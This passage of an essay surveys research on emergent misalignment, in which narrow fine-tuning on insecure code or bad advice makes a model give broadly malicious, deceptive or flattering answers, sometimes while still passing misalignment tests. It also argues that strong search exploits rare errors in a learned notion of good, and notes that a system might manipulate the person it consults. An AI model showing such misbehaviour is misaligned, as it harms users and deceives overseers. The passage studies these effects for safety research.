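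Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss, but that character also gives malicious answers about everything else. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) finds that this general change is more stable and more efficient than one limited to the task. In a research update on the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, models did learn to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere, but only because a penalty discouraged changes on other topics.

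This supports Wentworth's hope in one respect. Training on a narrow task changed behaviour through a broad, morally loaded feature that the network already had, and he needs good examples to work the same way. Some evidence suggests they can. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Malicious answers fell to 0.5%, although the new data contained no code.

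The same result is also worrying because nobody chose the feature. Soligo and colleagues note that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. Standard tests can also miss the change at first. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the model still passed the researchers' tests for misalignment. The health advice did not fully undo the original training either, since the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

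### Is there one concept of bad behaviour?

Later work questions whether a single general feature explains emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 combinations of an open model and a harmful dataset. Before fine-tuning, it measured how far the model's representation of each test question lay from the average representation of the training questions. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to that average drew the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The relation is probably weaker for single questions, because the study averaged answers in groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best layer of each model.

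Rewriting datasets in a different format without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. In one model, the internal direction of change was similar for bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse.

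Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil persona. Their evidence does not rule out the features that Wang and colleagues found in a different model with a different method, but the newer results make it less likely that all harmful training acts through the same internal direction. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that insecure code and bad advice activated different mixes of features. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers.

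The evidence that good examples quickly repair a model is also less secure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but that most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. It is unknown whether answer length affected the OpenAI result.

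*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. If "bad" is several loosely connected concepts inside a network, "good" may be too, and training on one kind of good behaviour might leave the others unchanged.

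### Searching for the highest score

Suppose training succeeds and a system chooses plans by a learned concept of "good". The concept agrees with people's on 9,999 of every 10,000 plans the system might consider. The remaining plan is harmful, but the system scores it above all the good ones. The table shows how often the system chooses a harmful plan if it picks the highest-scoring plan from a random sample.

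| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

The concept is equally accurate in every row. A more thorough search is more likely to find one of the rare errors, as a search for adversarial examples is with an image classifier. A test on 100 ordinary plans would miss the problem 99% of the time.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, concludes from this kind of failure that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough to optimise. Whether this is true depends on the errors. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that the true values and errors are normally distributed with the same spread. The best-scoring of 10 plans then has a true value about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the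 best-scoring of 100,000 about 3.1. Half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is error, but searching more plans still finds better ones. Strong optimisation is dangerous when a few errors are much larger than the real differences between plans.

One safeguard is for the system to ask a person whenever its hypotheses about what is good conflict strongly. In the example with the table, two concepts with independent errors would both misjudge the same plan only once in 100 million, which reduces the risk with 100,000 plans to about 0.1%. Concepts learned from the same data would probably share many errors, so the real benefit would be smaller. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* describes this safeguard for a different kind of system and warns that learning values is harder because the system might manipulate the person it asks. The follow-up essay adds that even a perfect model of human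 judgement would select plans that look good to people but may not be good.

Optimists reply that the errors need not exist. Wentworth points out that if alignment by default works, the system pursues a basically correct model of human values instead of an approximation fitted to ratings. It could then design successors without passing on errors that grow with each generation. Training can also bring a concept closer to the human one, as it did for the classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions.

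*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that models such as Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic, 2024) have led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, leaving important decisions to such systems would be safer, and retraining them could make them worse by replacing that concept with narrower human aims. But if the concept agrees with the human one only under present conditions, further reinforcement learning could exploit the differences. The essay does not settle which is true.
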